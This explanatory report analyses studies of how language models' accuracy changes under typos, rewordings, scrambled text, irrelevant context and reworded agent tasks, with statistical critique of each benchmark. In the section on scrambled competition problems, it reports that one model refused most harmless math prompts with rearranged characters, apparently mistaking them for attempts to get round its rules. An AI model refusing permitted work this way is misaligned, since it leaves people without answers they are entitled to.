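Mirzadeh and colleagues were struck by how much scores varied between the 50 versions of the test. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. By the same formula, the standard error at 79% accuracy is 4 points. If every answer were an independent draw, the best and worst of 50 scores would typically be about 18 points apart, which is more than the observed gap.

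Desi Ivanova and two colleagues had already raised the statistical problem in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts. They pointed out that Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated a model's score on the original questions as exact, when it is an estimate from a small sample. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant on Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question should get it right under every choice of names, not just 80% of the time, so any variation is a sign of trouble.

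This is a fair point, and it is really a point about flips. The spread of scores between the 50 versions allows a rough estimate of how often a model gets one variant of a question right and another wrong. Rearranging the formula used earlier for GPT-4.1, the share is 2*Ns*², where *N* is 100 and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores:

| Model | Accuracy on the variants | Two variants disagree | Expected if errors fell at random |
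|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 41.4% | 25% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 79.1% | 18% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 7% | 10% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 7% | 14% |

Disagreement became much rarer as models improved, but it stayed at or above half the chance level in models ranging from one that got most questions wrong to one that got nearly all of them right. The limit view predicts this result when disagreement is corrected for accuracy. However, some variants have harder arithmetic than others, which would produce disagreement even in a model that never misread a question. Random sampling adds more disagreement for o1-preview, because the testers could not switch it off.

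### The re-evaluation of 2026

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the test again on 20 of the open models. They analysed the answers with a statistical model that allows each question its own difficulty. It assumes that

log-odds of a correct answer = level of the question + shift for variants,

where the level differs between the 100 questions and the shift is the same for all of them. If a model finds the toy question hard, it will probably fail many of the 50 variants, and the analysis treats these failures as one hard question instead of 50 separate pieces of bad news.

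For the base version of Gemma 2 9B, the estimated shift multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.43. If the model had a 90% chance of answering a question correctly in its original form, it would have about a 79% chance on a variant, and a 50% chance would fall to 30%. To test how much such estimates depend on the choice of questions, Długosz and colleagues re-estimated the shift 2,000 times, each time drawing 100 questions at random from the set of 100, with repeats allowed. They counted a shift as significant if it had the same direction in almost every sample.

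Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants, and none did significantly better. If the variants had made no difference, chance would produce about one significant result in 20 tests. After a correction for the number of models, only Phi-2's fall from 60.0% to 39.7% was still significant.

Even so, something about the variants probably made them harder than the originals. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5 points. These are not 19 independent results, though, because the models all answered the same questions.

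Larger numbers are one possible explanation for the drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers close to the original range and thought the difference too small to matter. Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and found that those in the variants were clearly larger. When they added number size to their analysis, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

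But larger numbers probably explain only part of the effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the individual calculations in the answers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. At those rates, the chance of at least one error in a question with four calculations would rise from 4.3% to 6.6%. That increase of 2.3 points is well short of the 8 points the model lost in their test, though not far from the 3.4 points it lost in the repeat.

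Arithmetic errors can also be hard to separate from reasoning errors. On the question about Valeria's toys, a version of Mistral 7B added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80, and reported an error in the problem.

The repeat also suggests a mistake in the original table of results. Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same score on the variants, 25.6%, for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B. Długosz and colleagues got 47.7% for the base version and 22.8% for the tuned one. The original table may show the tuned model's score in both rows. If so, the largest drop that the original paper reports for new names and numbers, 24 points for the base version, is an error. The drop in the repeat was 0.3 points.

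#### Other ways of asking

Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight affected models four other prompts. The questions stayed the same, but the worked examples showed a different way of setting out the solution:

- plain sentences in new wording
- sections headed "Given", "To find" and "Solution"
- a short Python function, which the researchers ran to get the answer
- a Python function with the same three sections

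For five of the eight models, the variants made no significant difference with any of the four prompts. Phi-2 did significantly worse on the variants with both ordinary-language prompts but not with either code prompt, which suggests that it understood the questions but had trouble with the arithmetic. Gemma 2B did worse on the variants with the plain-sentence prompt but not with the three-section prompt. Długosz and colleagues suggest that listing the quantities first helped it keep track of them. Phi-3.5 mini's drop was barely significant with one of the code prompts.

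One model's prompt brittleness was larger than most of the effects under study. On the same original questions, the base version of Llama 3 8B got 55% right with the standard prompt, 21% with the plain sentences and 16% with the three sections. Many of the extra failures were empty answers, so the new format seems to have stopped the model from answering, and more lenient grading would not have helped in those cases.

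#### What the reply leaves open

The re-evaluation weakens the case that the accuracy of small open models from 2023 and 2024 collapses when the numbers in a problem change. It provides much less evidence about frontier models, because Długosz and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and left out GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the two o1 models for reasons of cost and access. They also left out problems with an added irrelevant clause, which had produced by far the largest drops in accuracy in the strongest models.

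A drop that is not statistically significant can still be real. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B lost 7.1 points, which was not significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight improvement in its odds of a correct answer to a fall to about a fifth of the original odds. Showing that a model is steady would take many more than 100 questions, enough to rule out a large drop.

### Scrambled competition problems

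GSM8K is too easy for current frontier models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It rewrites each problem in 13 ways without changing its numbers or answer. The prompt explains any rule the model needs to undo the rewriting.

A computer program can restore every problem exactly, so no information is lost. But most of the rewritten problems are very hard to read:

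| Kind of change | What happens to the problem |
|---|---|
| Words | "not not" comes before numbers and adjectives; opposites replace words, with a list of definitions; labels such as "3(p)" replace terms |
| Two problems mixed | lines, words or single characters alternate between two problems, and the model must solve one |
| Order | the sentences, the words, or the letters within each word come in reverse |
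| Grids | the text runs in zigzags, up and down columns, or around the edge of a rectangle |

Only a few of these changes resemble anything a user might type. A double "not" is clumsy but readable, and so is a problem with its sentences in reverse order. Replacing words with their opposites preserves the meaning only if the reader applies the definitions. The character-level changes turn the prompt into a cipher that the model has to decode before it can solve the problem, so a wrong answer can come from either step.

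The frontier models of early 2026 generally did well. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer most prompts that involved rearranged characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that safety training leads the model to treat such text as an attempt to get round its rules. The refusals are a serious failure for anyone who needs an answer, but they don't show that the model couldn't do the mathematics.

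The open reasoning models did much worse. Scores fell by an average of 47% for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and 53% for Nemotron 7B. Some models got nothing right when single characters alternated between two problems.

Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is "overfit to standard textual formatting", but the failures fit at least as well with a narrower explanation, that these models had trouble decoding the altered text. All the models coped fairly well with the changes to words, which come closest to ordinary rewording. The open models failed mostly where they had to decode single characters, which is difficult because models read text in fragments of several letters. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text zigzagged along rows, but 65% when it zigzagged along columns. The testers also marked an answer wrong if it reached a limit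 of about 32,000 word fragments, and slow decoding could use up much of that allowance.

So the benchmark is good evidence that leading models had become better at reading damaged text, but weaker evidence about whether a typo or paraphrase would change their answers.

### Shakespeare before the question

To remove decoding from the test, Golikov and colleagues also gave models several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open models still did worse than they did on a single problem, while the frontier models were less affected.

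Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, tried something simpler, and closer to a pure test of irrelevant context. They put long passages from Shakespeare's plays in front of a problem and left the problem itself exactly as it was. These are the results for five reasoning models on 400 problems of olympiad difficulty, with the average length of the reasoning in word fragments:

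| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Length, problem alone | Length after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

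With 400 problems, the standard error of each score is about 2 points. The small loss for Gemini 3 Flash could therefore be chance, but the loss of almost 10 points for gpt-oss-120b is very unlikely to be. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.6% with and without Shakespeare, while gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

The Shakespeare passage was clearly unrelated to the problem, and the models apparently recognised this. Rodionov and colleagues read the reasoning of an older Qwen model and found only brief remarks that the passage was irrelevant. The errors therefore have a different cause from the mistake of subtracting the small kiwis. With the extra text, the Qwen model did 12% less reasoning before reaching its first possible answer and 36% less afterwards, when it was mostly checking.

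Rodionov and colleagues confirmed this by removing the last 64 word fragments from finished reasoning and letting the model continue. The model stopped reasoning within the next 64 fragments 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when it also contained about 16,000 fragments of irrelevant text. The reasoning before the cut was the same in both cases, so the irrelevant text itself made the model more likely to stop.

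On a subset of 30 olympiad problems, with 50 attempts at each, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b lost little accuracy on the easy problems and the most on the medium and hard ones. A model that skips a check loses no accuracy when its first answer is right, which may explain the small loss on easy problems.

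## Typos, padding and paraphrases given to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 2026

Typos are far more common in prompts than zigzag text or Shakespeare pasted before the question. In March 2026, Romanou and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, published a benchmark called Brittlebench. They used it to measure how much typos hurt the performance of two leading commercial models of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. An October revision changed many of the results for the open models and supersedes the earlier version.

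The questions came from six multiple-choice tests: MMLU (academic subjects), ARC (school subjects), GPQA (graduate-level subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (word problems) and LogiQA (logical reasoning).

### Fifteen kinds of change

Romanou and colleagues altered each question in 15 ways, which they sorted into four groups:

- *Word-level changes:* typos, missing small words such as "of" and "to", spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, words run together, and words split in two.
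- *Padding:* five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text.
- *Added context:* a persona, an emotional phrase, or an explanatory paraphrase alongside the original.
- *Paraphrases:* new vocabulary, new sentence structure, or a free rewording, all written by GPT-4o.

The word-level changes are heavier than the name suggests. The typo program gives each word a 50% chance of an error, far above most people's error rate. The extra-space program inserts up to ten spaces after about one character in ten, apparently inside words as well as between them. At that rate, a six-letter word has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of being split. One or two slips in a message would probably reduce accuracy much less than these tests suggest.

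Such heavy damage could easily remove something the answer depends on, so three experts compared original and altered questions for the four riskiest changes: typos, missing words, joined words and split words. GPT-5 then applied the experts' rule to 2,400 pairs and found only five in which the alteration had spoiled the question, for example by breaking up "greater than".

That 0.2% failure rate is probably too low. GPT-5's verdicts matched the experts' 94% of the time. If it flagged as few pairs in the experts' sample as in its own, most of the remaining 6% must be pairs the experts thought had lost something. A wrong answer to a spoiled question isn't brittleness, and 6% is large compared with the accuracy drops the benchmark measures.

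### Which changes did the damage

For each group, the main results give the drop from the most harmful change in that group, in percentage points. These are the figures for prompts without worked examples:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
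| GPT-5 | 73.97% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71% | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

The commercial models look much steadier than Llama 3.1 8B in the last column almost entirely because padding and added context hurt them less. Word-level changes lowered the scores of all eight models in the main test by between 6.49 and 9.42 points. With typos alone, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B both lost 9.32 points, although this was 13% of GPT-5's correct answers and 21% of Llama's.

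Taking the worst change in each group also exaggerates the contrast. Averaged over all 15 changes, the drop was 1.5 points for Claude, 4.1 for GPT-5 and 4.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. On this measure GPT-5 was only slightly steadier than Llama, which answered fewer than half of the clean questions correctly.

The two commercial models differed most clearly on paraphrases. Claude lost at most 0.38 points and GPT-5 lost up to 5.66, while no open model lost more than 1.18. Romanou and colleagues warn that paraphrases written by a language model may make questions easier, either because they standardise the language or because models do well on text that models wrote. Clumsy rewordings by people could therefore lower scores more than these paraphrases did.

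Typos and missing words lowered GPT-5's score by 8 to 9 points, while padding barely changed it. Oddly, the other ten changes each lowered it by 3.5 to 5.7 points, though they were as different as a persona and a full paraphrase. Spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.68 points, compared with 0.19 for Claude. GPT-5 may have been that sensitive to any change inside the text. But a loss this uniform could also arise if the clean and padded runs differed from the others in some setting, so the runs would be worth repeating.

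The results also varied widely between the six tests. To see how much the averages depended on the choice of tests, the researchers recalculated them 10,000 times, each time drawing six tests at random with repeats allowed. In 95% of the draws, GPT-5's worst paraphrase drop was between 0.7 and 12.4 points, its word-level drop was between 4.1 and 17.2, and Claude's word-level drop was between 4.2 and 10.1. Six tests are therefore too few to show that Claude is less affected by damaged words in general.

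### Dividing the variance

A drop in average accuracy misses flips that cancel out. Romanou and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the variation in a model's results came from the wording. They scored each answer as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and divided the variance of these scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

The part between questions, or item part, is large if some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The part within a question, or prompt part, is large if the same question is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, depending on the wording. Here is an example with three questions in four wordings each:

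| Question | Correct answers | Average score | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

The three averages have a mean of 0.5, so the item part is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.167. The prompt part is (0 + 0.25 + 0) / 3 = 0.083. The total is 0.25, so the prompt's share is one third.

This share is closely related to the earlier correction for accuracy. If a model answers a question correctly in a share *p* of wordings, the variance within that question is *p*(1 − *p*), and two wordings drawn at random disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The total variance is *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's overall accuracy. So

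prompt share = share of flips / 2*a*(1 − *a*),

where 2*a*(1 − *a*) is again the share of flips expected by chance.

In the March version, the prompt's share was about half for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Most of these shares are higher than the fifth to a third in the answers Hua and colleagues collected, as expected, because the prompt changes were much harsher than the tidy templates Hua and colleagues used.

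#### Why a strong model can have a high share

A model that always gets nine of ten questions right, and gets the tenth right in half of the wordings, has an accuracy of 95%. The variance due to the prompt is 0.25 / 10 = 0.025 and the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the prompt's share is 53%. The share was only a third in the example with three questions, even though that model flipped on 17% of questions between two random wordings, compared with 5% here.

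The prompt share can rise even when the model's brittleness hasn't changed. If an earlier model had the same unsteady question but always failed three of the other nine, its accuracy would be 65% and its prompt share 11%. If its successor learned to answer those three, the share would rise to 53%, while the number of flips stayed the same.

The prompt share measures how much of a model's remaining variation depends on wording, but a user cares how often a typo will change an answer, so the share doesn't show which of two strong models is safer to use. This also weakens one possible test of the limit view. A figure corrected for accuracy may stay high across generations because the consistently hard questions have disappeared, even if flips become rare. A fair comparison needs both the share and the flip rate.

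At the other extreme, a model that made a new guess for each wording would have a prompt share close to 100%. Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. They attribute this to saturation, meaning that many models had reached a similar level of knowledge. Guessing seems a more likely explanation for small models answering GPQA's graduate-level questions.

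The share also includes some chance variation, because each prompt ran only once and recent models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) sent 270 requests for advice to several models ten times each, without changing the wording. GPT-5.5 answered 97.0% of the requests consistently, Gemini 3.1 94.4% and Claude 4.7 92.2%. These rates don't carry over to multiple-choice questions, and Romanou and colleagues set Claude's sampling temperature to zero. Any remaining chance variation would have had little effect on the average drops, since about as many answers would change to right as to wrong.

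### Writing out the reasoning

A model that reasons in writing before answering may be able to recover the word a typo obscures. Romanou and colleagues tested this by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step through clean questions and versions with three of the most harmful word-level changes: typos, missing small words and extra spaces.

| Claude Opus 4.5 | Clean | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
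| Answer only | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| Reasoning first | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

Reasoning reduced the drop by 15%, from 2.79 points to 2.38. (Romanou and colleagues give 17%, apparently because they divided the 0.41-point difference by 2.38 instead of 2.79.) The reduction is statistically significant because the comparison covers more than 80,000 pairs of answers, but it is very small.

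Reasoning may not have made Claude more robust to altered prompts. Without reasoning, the alterations raised its error rate from 8.00% to 10.79%, an increase of 35%. With reasoning, they raised it from 6.98% to 9.36%, an increase of 34%. Reasoning removed about one error in eight on both clean and altered questions. Accuracy fell by 2.38 points with reasoning, compared with 2.79 without it, because the error rate started lower, which is a mild form of the ceiling effect.

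Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only when the damaged prompt does not also damage the reasoning. GPT-5 rated Claude's written reasoning from 0 to 100, and its ratings were 2 to 3 points lower for altered questions. Reasoning that led to correct answers also tended to be rated higher. The suggestion is plausible, but these ratings support it only weakly, because GPT-5 saw the correct answer while rating and may have marked some reasoning down for leading to a different one.

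### How much the results say about scale

Romanou and colleagues argue that their findings challenge the idea that scale will eliminate brittleness, and write that damage to words is "not fully mitigated by scale alone". Claude's loss of 6.49 points supports that wording, but the results do not support the much stronger claim that scale does not help.

Size clearly helped within the Llama family. The average of the four worst drops was 11.45 points for Llama 3.1 8B and about 5.7 for the 70B version. The pattern was less regular in Qwen3, where the average was 4.60 points at 4 billion parameters, 6.63 at 8 billion and 3.57 at 32 billion. *LANTERN* (2026), which tested small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, found no clear relation between size and resistance to typos. Its results differed so much between tests that some models scored slightly higher with typos than without.

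The GPT-5 result is the weakest evidence in the case against scale, because the model ran with minimal thinking. It scored 73.97% on unaltered prompts, below Qwen3 4B, which surely does not reflect the two models' abilities. The Qwen models could apparently reason at length before answering. Romanou and colleagues call their GPT-5 result a lower bound on its performance under altered prompts, and note that many testers run the model this way to save computing costs. The result is relevant to those testers, but it doesn't show how GPT-5 handles typos with more thinking.

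#### Signs of a scoring problem

Some of the scores are too low to be explained by wrong answers alone. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.67% when the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, while random guessing would get roughly a fifth to a quarter of these multiple-choice questions right. The most likely explanation is that many responses contained no answer the scoring program could read. This is a failure for anyone who needs an answer in a fixed format, but it doesn't mean the quotation marks made the model choose the wrong option.

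The revision is further evidence that scoring matters. The same model, Qwen3 8B, had a clean score of 48.7% in March and 78.5% in October. The March version compared the probabilities of the answer options, while the revised results probably come from letting models reason freely and then requiring the answer inside a marked tag. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average drop from the three kinds of padding rose from 2.4 points to 9.5. If the new procedure explains this increase, it made the same padding look about four times as harmful.

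Typos, missing words and extra spaces lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points in the main results and by 2.79 points in the reasoning test when it answered directly. The reasoning test left out responses with no readable answer, which may explain part of the gap, but the weighting also differed. The main results count all six tests equally, while the reasoning test counts every question equally and so gives most of the weight to MMLU, where typos lowered Claude's score by only about 2%. Using a judge that reads for meaning could show how much of the loss came from wrong answers rather than unreadable ones.

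On programming problems, word-level changes reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37.20% to 0.92% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.56% to 1.83%. Romanou and colleagues found that the models copied the errors in the prompts into their programs, writing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The logic is correct, but the program can't run. A person would probably recognize the stray spaces in the request as a mistake and leave them out of the code.

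### Models released in 2026

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest comparable test of a newer model in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. They tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026, both without reasoning and with reasoning set to high. In one word in ten, they either replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("expkains") or swapped two adjacent letters ("meltde"). This rate of typos is much closer to ordinary typing than the rates in Brittlebench. They used 100 questions each from GSM8K and three tests of reading and common sense.

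| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop with wrong keys | Drop with swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 14.6 points | 15.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 8.0 points | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 9.3 points | 5.0 points |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 14.7 points | 8.7 points |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 without reasoning were both steadier than Llama, but GPT-5.4 showed no sign of improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 was more sensitive with reasoning, and wrong-key typos then lowered its score by about as many points as they lowered Llama's. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps instead of correcting it.

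This result comes from only 400 questions and needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. If the four scores were independent, the difference of 5.4 points between the two wrong-key drops would have a standard error of about 3.5. The true standard error is probably smaller because both versions answered the same questions, but chance remains a possible explanation. Claude's result in Brittlebench, based on far more questions, was weak evidence for the opposite.

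Some of the typos also changed the problem. A wrong key can turn 14 into 15, and the model may then solve the altered problem correctly but be marked wrong. In the small open models, swapped characters made a correct mathematics answer wrong 77% of the time when they affected a number and 33% of the time when they did not. Altered numbers could therefore explain much of GPT-5.4's loss from swaps on GSM8K, which was 15 points without reasoning and 23 with it. They can't explain most of the loss from wrong keys, because with high reasoning that loss was greatest on a test of choosing how a passage continues (23 points) and on yes-or-no questions about a text (19 points), which seldom depend on a single digit.

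Zhu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write out its steps on GSM8K. Its score on clean prompts rose from 42% to 90%, and its score on prompts with swapped letters rose from 40% to 70%, so the gap grew from 2 points to 20. This is not good evidence that reasoning made GPT-4o more brittle, because it had few correct answers to lose without the steps.

Typos in Korean harm recent models too. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) altered the letters that make up Korean syllables. This lowered accuracy in both Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 235B, even though the prompt warned that the questions might contain typos. Altering letters reduced accuracy more than deleting spaces did.

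Formats that produce very poor results are rare, but they have not disappeared either. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks when prompted in a standard format with worked examples, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 87% on all five. On one of these tasks, GPT-5.4 got 143 of 154 questions right with a simpler prompt without examples. The paper attributes the low score on that task to the prompt format, not to a lack of ability. This resembles GPT-4o's failure with a question mark as separator.

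Paraphrases seem to do less harm than typos, unless the new wording requires an extra step of logic. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models families of logically equivalent questions. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across only 86.6% of the families, with or without reasoning. With reasoning, most of the inconsistency came from questions about words such as "all" and "some", and its consistency was 97.7% when those questions were excluded. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 98.7% when a sentence was put into the passive voice, but 72.4% when "if A, then B" became "if not B, then not A", which has the same meaning but takes some thought to recognise.

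*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on scientific problems that took 3 to 13 turns to solve. It found that models with higher scores on the clean problems could lose more when a problem was altered partway through. But most of its 13 types of alteration change the content, for example by adding a false premise, removing a necessary condition or misquoting data. Only a few, such as replacing a scientific term with an equivalent one, could count as preserving the meaning. No published test appears to have measured how typos and paraphrases affect the leading models of October 2026.

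## Reworded instructions to agents and reworded tests of honesty and moral choice, 2026

An *agent* is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps. The model chooses an action, such as a web search or a change to a booking, receives the result, and then either chooses another action or ends the task. An agent that misreads its instructions may search for the wrong thing and base every later step on what it finds, whereas a chatbot that misreads a question gives one bad answer. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether agents do equally well when a request is reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

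### Fifteen models and two sets of tasks

The team, based at Princeton University, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. Each model worked as an agent on two sets of tasks:

- *GAIA* has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code. Each has a short answer, and the agent's answer must match it exactly, apart from small differences in formatting.
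- *τ-bench* puts the agent in the customer service department of an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent passes if the airline's database ends up in the right state. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task. For the main results, it was instructed to imitate how people really type, with typos, abbreviations, sentence fragments and casual punctuation. In τ-bench, the simulated customer used the new style throughout the conversation.

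### The robustness ratio

The measure of prompt robustness compares accuracy on the reworded tasks with accuracy on the originals:

ratio = accuracy on reworded tasks ÷ accuracy on original tasks, or 1 if the result is higher than 1.

An agent that completes 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the reworded ones scores 72 ÷ 80 = 0.90. If it completes 84% of the reworded tasks instead, it scores 1.

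Like any comparison of averages, the ratio misses flips that cancel out. The cap also means that a group of agents equally good under both wordings would average slightly less than 1. Chance would push their measured ratios a little above 1 about as often as below it, and the cap lowers only the high ones to 1.

A weak agent can get a perfect ratio too. Claude 3 Haiku completed 20.5% of the airline tasks, but Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a ratio of 1.00. Because the ratio is relative, it can also be higher for the more accurate of two agents that lose the same number of points. On GAIA, rewording lowered the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash by about 9.5 points each, but their ratios are 0.82 and 0.88 respectively because the newer model had a much higher score before rewording.

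### Results by model

Rabanser and colleagues publish detailed scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* website. The table below combines the tracker's averages over both sets of tasks with GAIA scores from Princeton's *Benchmark* page and Gemini scores from its *Provider* page. Most of the τ-bench ratios are calculated back from the averages and could be off by 0.01 or 0.02. The rows for the two Claude Opus models were identified by matching the scores to what the paper reports about those models' accuracy and calibration.

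| Model | Released | Accuracy on GAIA | Ratio on GAIA | Ratio on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 68.5% | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.2, no added reasoning | December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
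| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 73.3% | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.88 | 0.92 |

On GAIA, the four models released in 2026 have an average ratio of 0.90, compared with 0.79 for the eleven older ones. This supports the fading view, and the ceiling effect can't explain it, because all of these agents got less than 80% of the questions right. On τ-bench, the newest models did no better than the older ones, averaging 0.90 compared with 0.91. Rabanser and colleagues describe the improvement in the latest models as modest.

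They suggest that the structure of the tasks explains why rewording hurt several models much more on GAIA. An airline agent has few valid actions, so it will often take the same one even if it reads the request slightly differently. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead to a different web search, and later steps compound the mistake.

Paraphrases written by GPT-4o lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by at most 0.38 points in Brittlebench, while rewording lowered it by about 16 points on GAIA. The type of rewording and task may explain the gap, since the GAIA rewordings were messier and the agent had to act on them over many steps. Scoring may also have contributed, because an agent that finds the right answer can still fail the exact match if the rewording leaves out an instruction about the answer's format.

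#### How much is chance

The τ-bench ratios are imprecise. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 60.3% and a ratio of 0.872. These figures fit 47 successes in 78 attempts with the original wording and 41 in 78 with the new wording, a difference of six. Seventy-eight attempts would mean three at each of the 26 tasks, although the paper describes five.

Rabanser and colleagues also measured how often agents succeed when the same prompt is repeated, which allows a rough check. If *p* is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed, its consistency on that task is

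(2*p* − 1)² = 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*).

The consistency score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. GPT-5.2's average consistency on τ-bench was 0.795. At that level, chance differences between runs would give the drop a standard error of about 4 points. The observed drop of 7.7 points is therefore suggestive but not conclusive, as is the apparent fall from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.7 on τ-bench. The larger losses on GAIA are much harder to attribute to chance, since GAIA has more than six times as many tasks.

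Repeated runs of agents differ so much that a simple count of flips would be misleading. GPT-5.5's consistency on GAIA was 0.60, so two runs with the same prompt disagreed on at least about a quarter of the questions. Comparing the five rewordings with the five repeats would separate brittleness from chance, but the study reports only average accuracy for the reworded runs.

#### Leaked answers

The final version also corrects a problem in the February 2026 preprint. Some agents could find the answers to GAIA questions, either in a file that came with the task or on websites that host copies of the test. This could have distorted the ratio in either direction. An agent that reads the answer from a file will get it right however the question is worded. An agent that finds a copy of the test by searching for the question's exact text may fail to find it once the text has changed. The team removed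 the answers from the files and blocked the common websites.

### Prompt robustness is a ninth of the reliability score

The paper's best-known finding is that about two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. It would be easy to cite this as evidence that brittleness persists, but the reliability score mostly measures other things. It is the average of three parts:

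- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar actions and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
- *Predictability* is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success. If an agent is 80% confident in each of a hundred tasks, it should complete about 80 of them.
- *Robustness* is itself the average of three ratios: one for reworded instructions, one for tools that fail, and one for changes in the format of the data or the tools.

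Prompt robustness therefore makes up one ninth of the reliability score, so raising an agent's ratio for reworded instructions from 0.70 to 1.00 would add only about 0.03. GPT-5.5 kept 91% of its accuracy on GAIA when the questions were reworded, but its reliability score was only 0.79, mainly because its consistency was 0.61.

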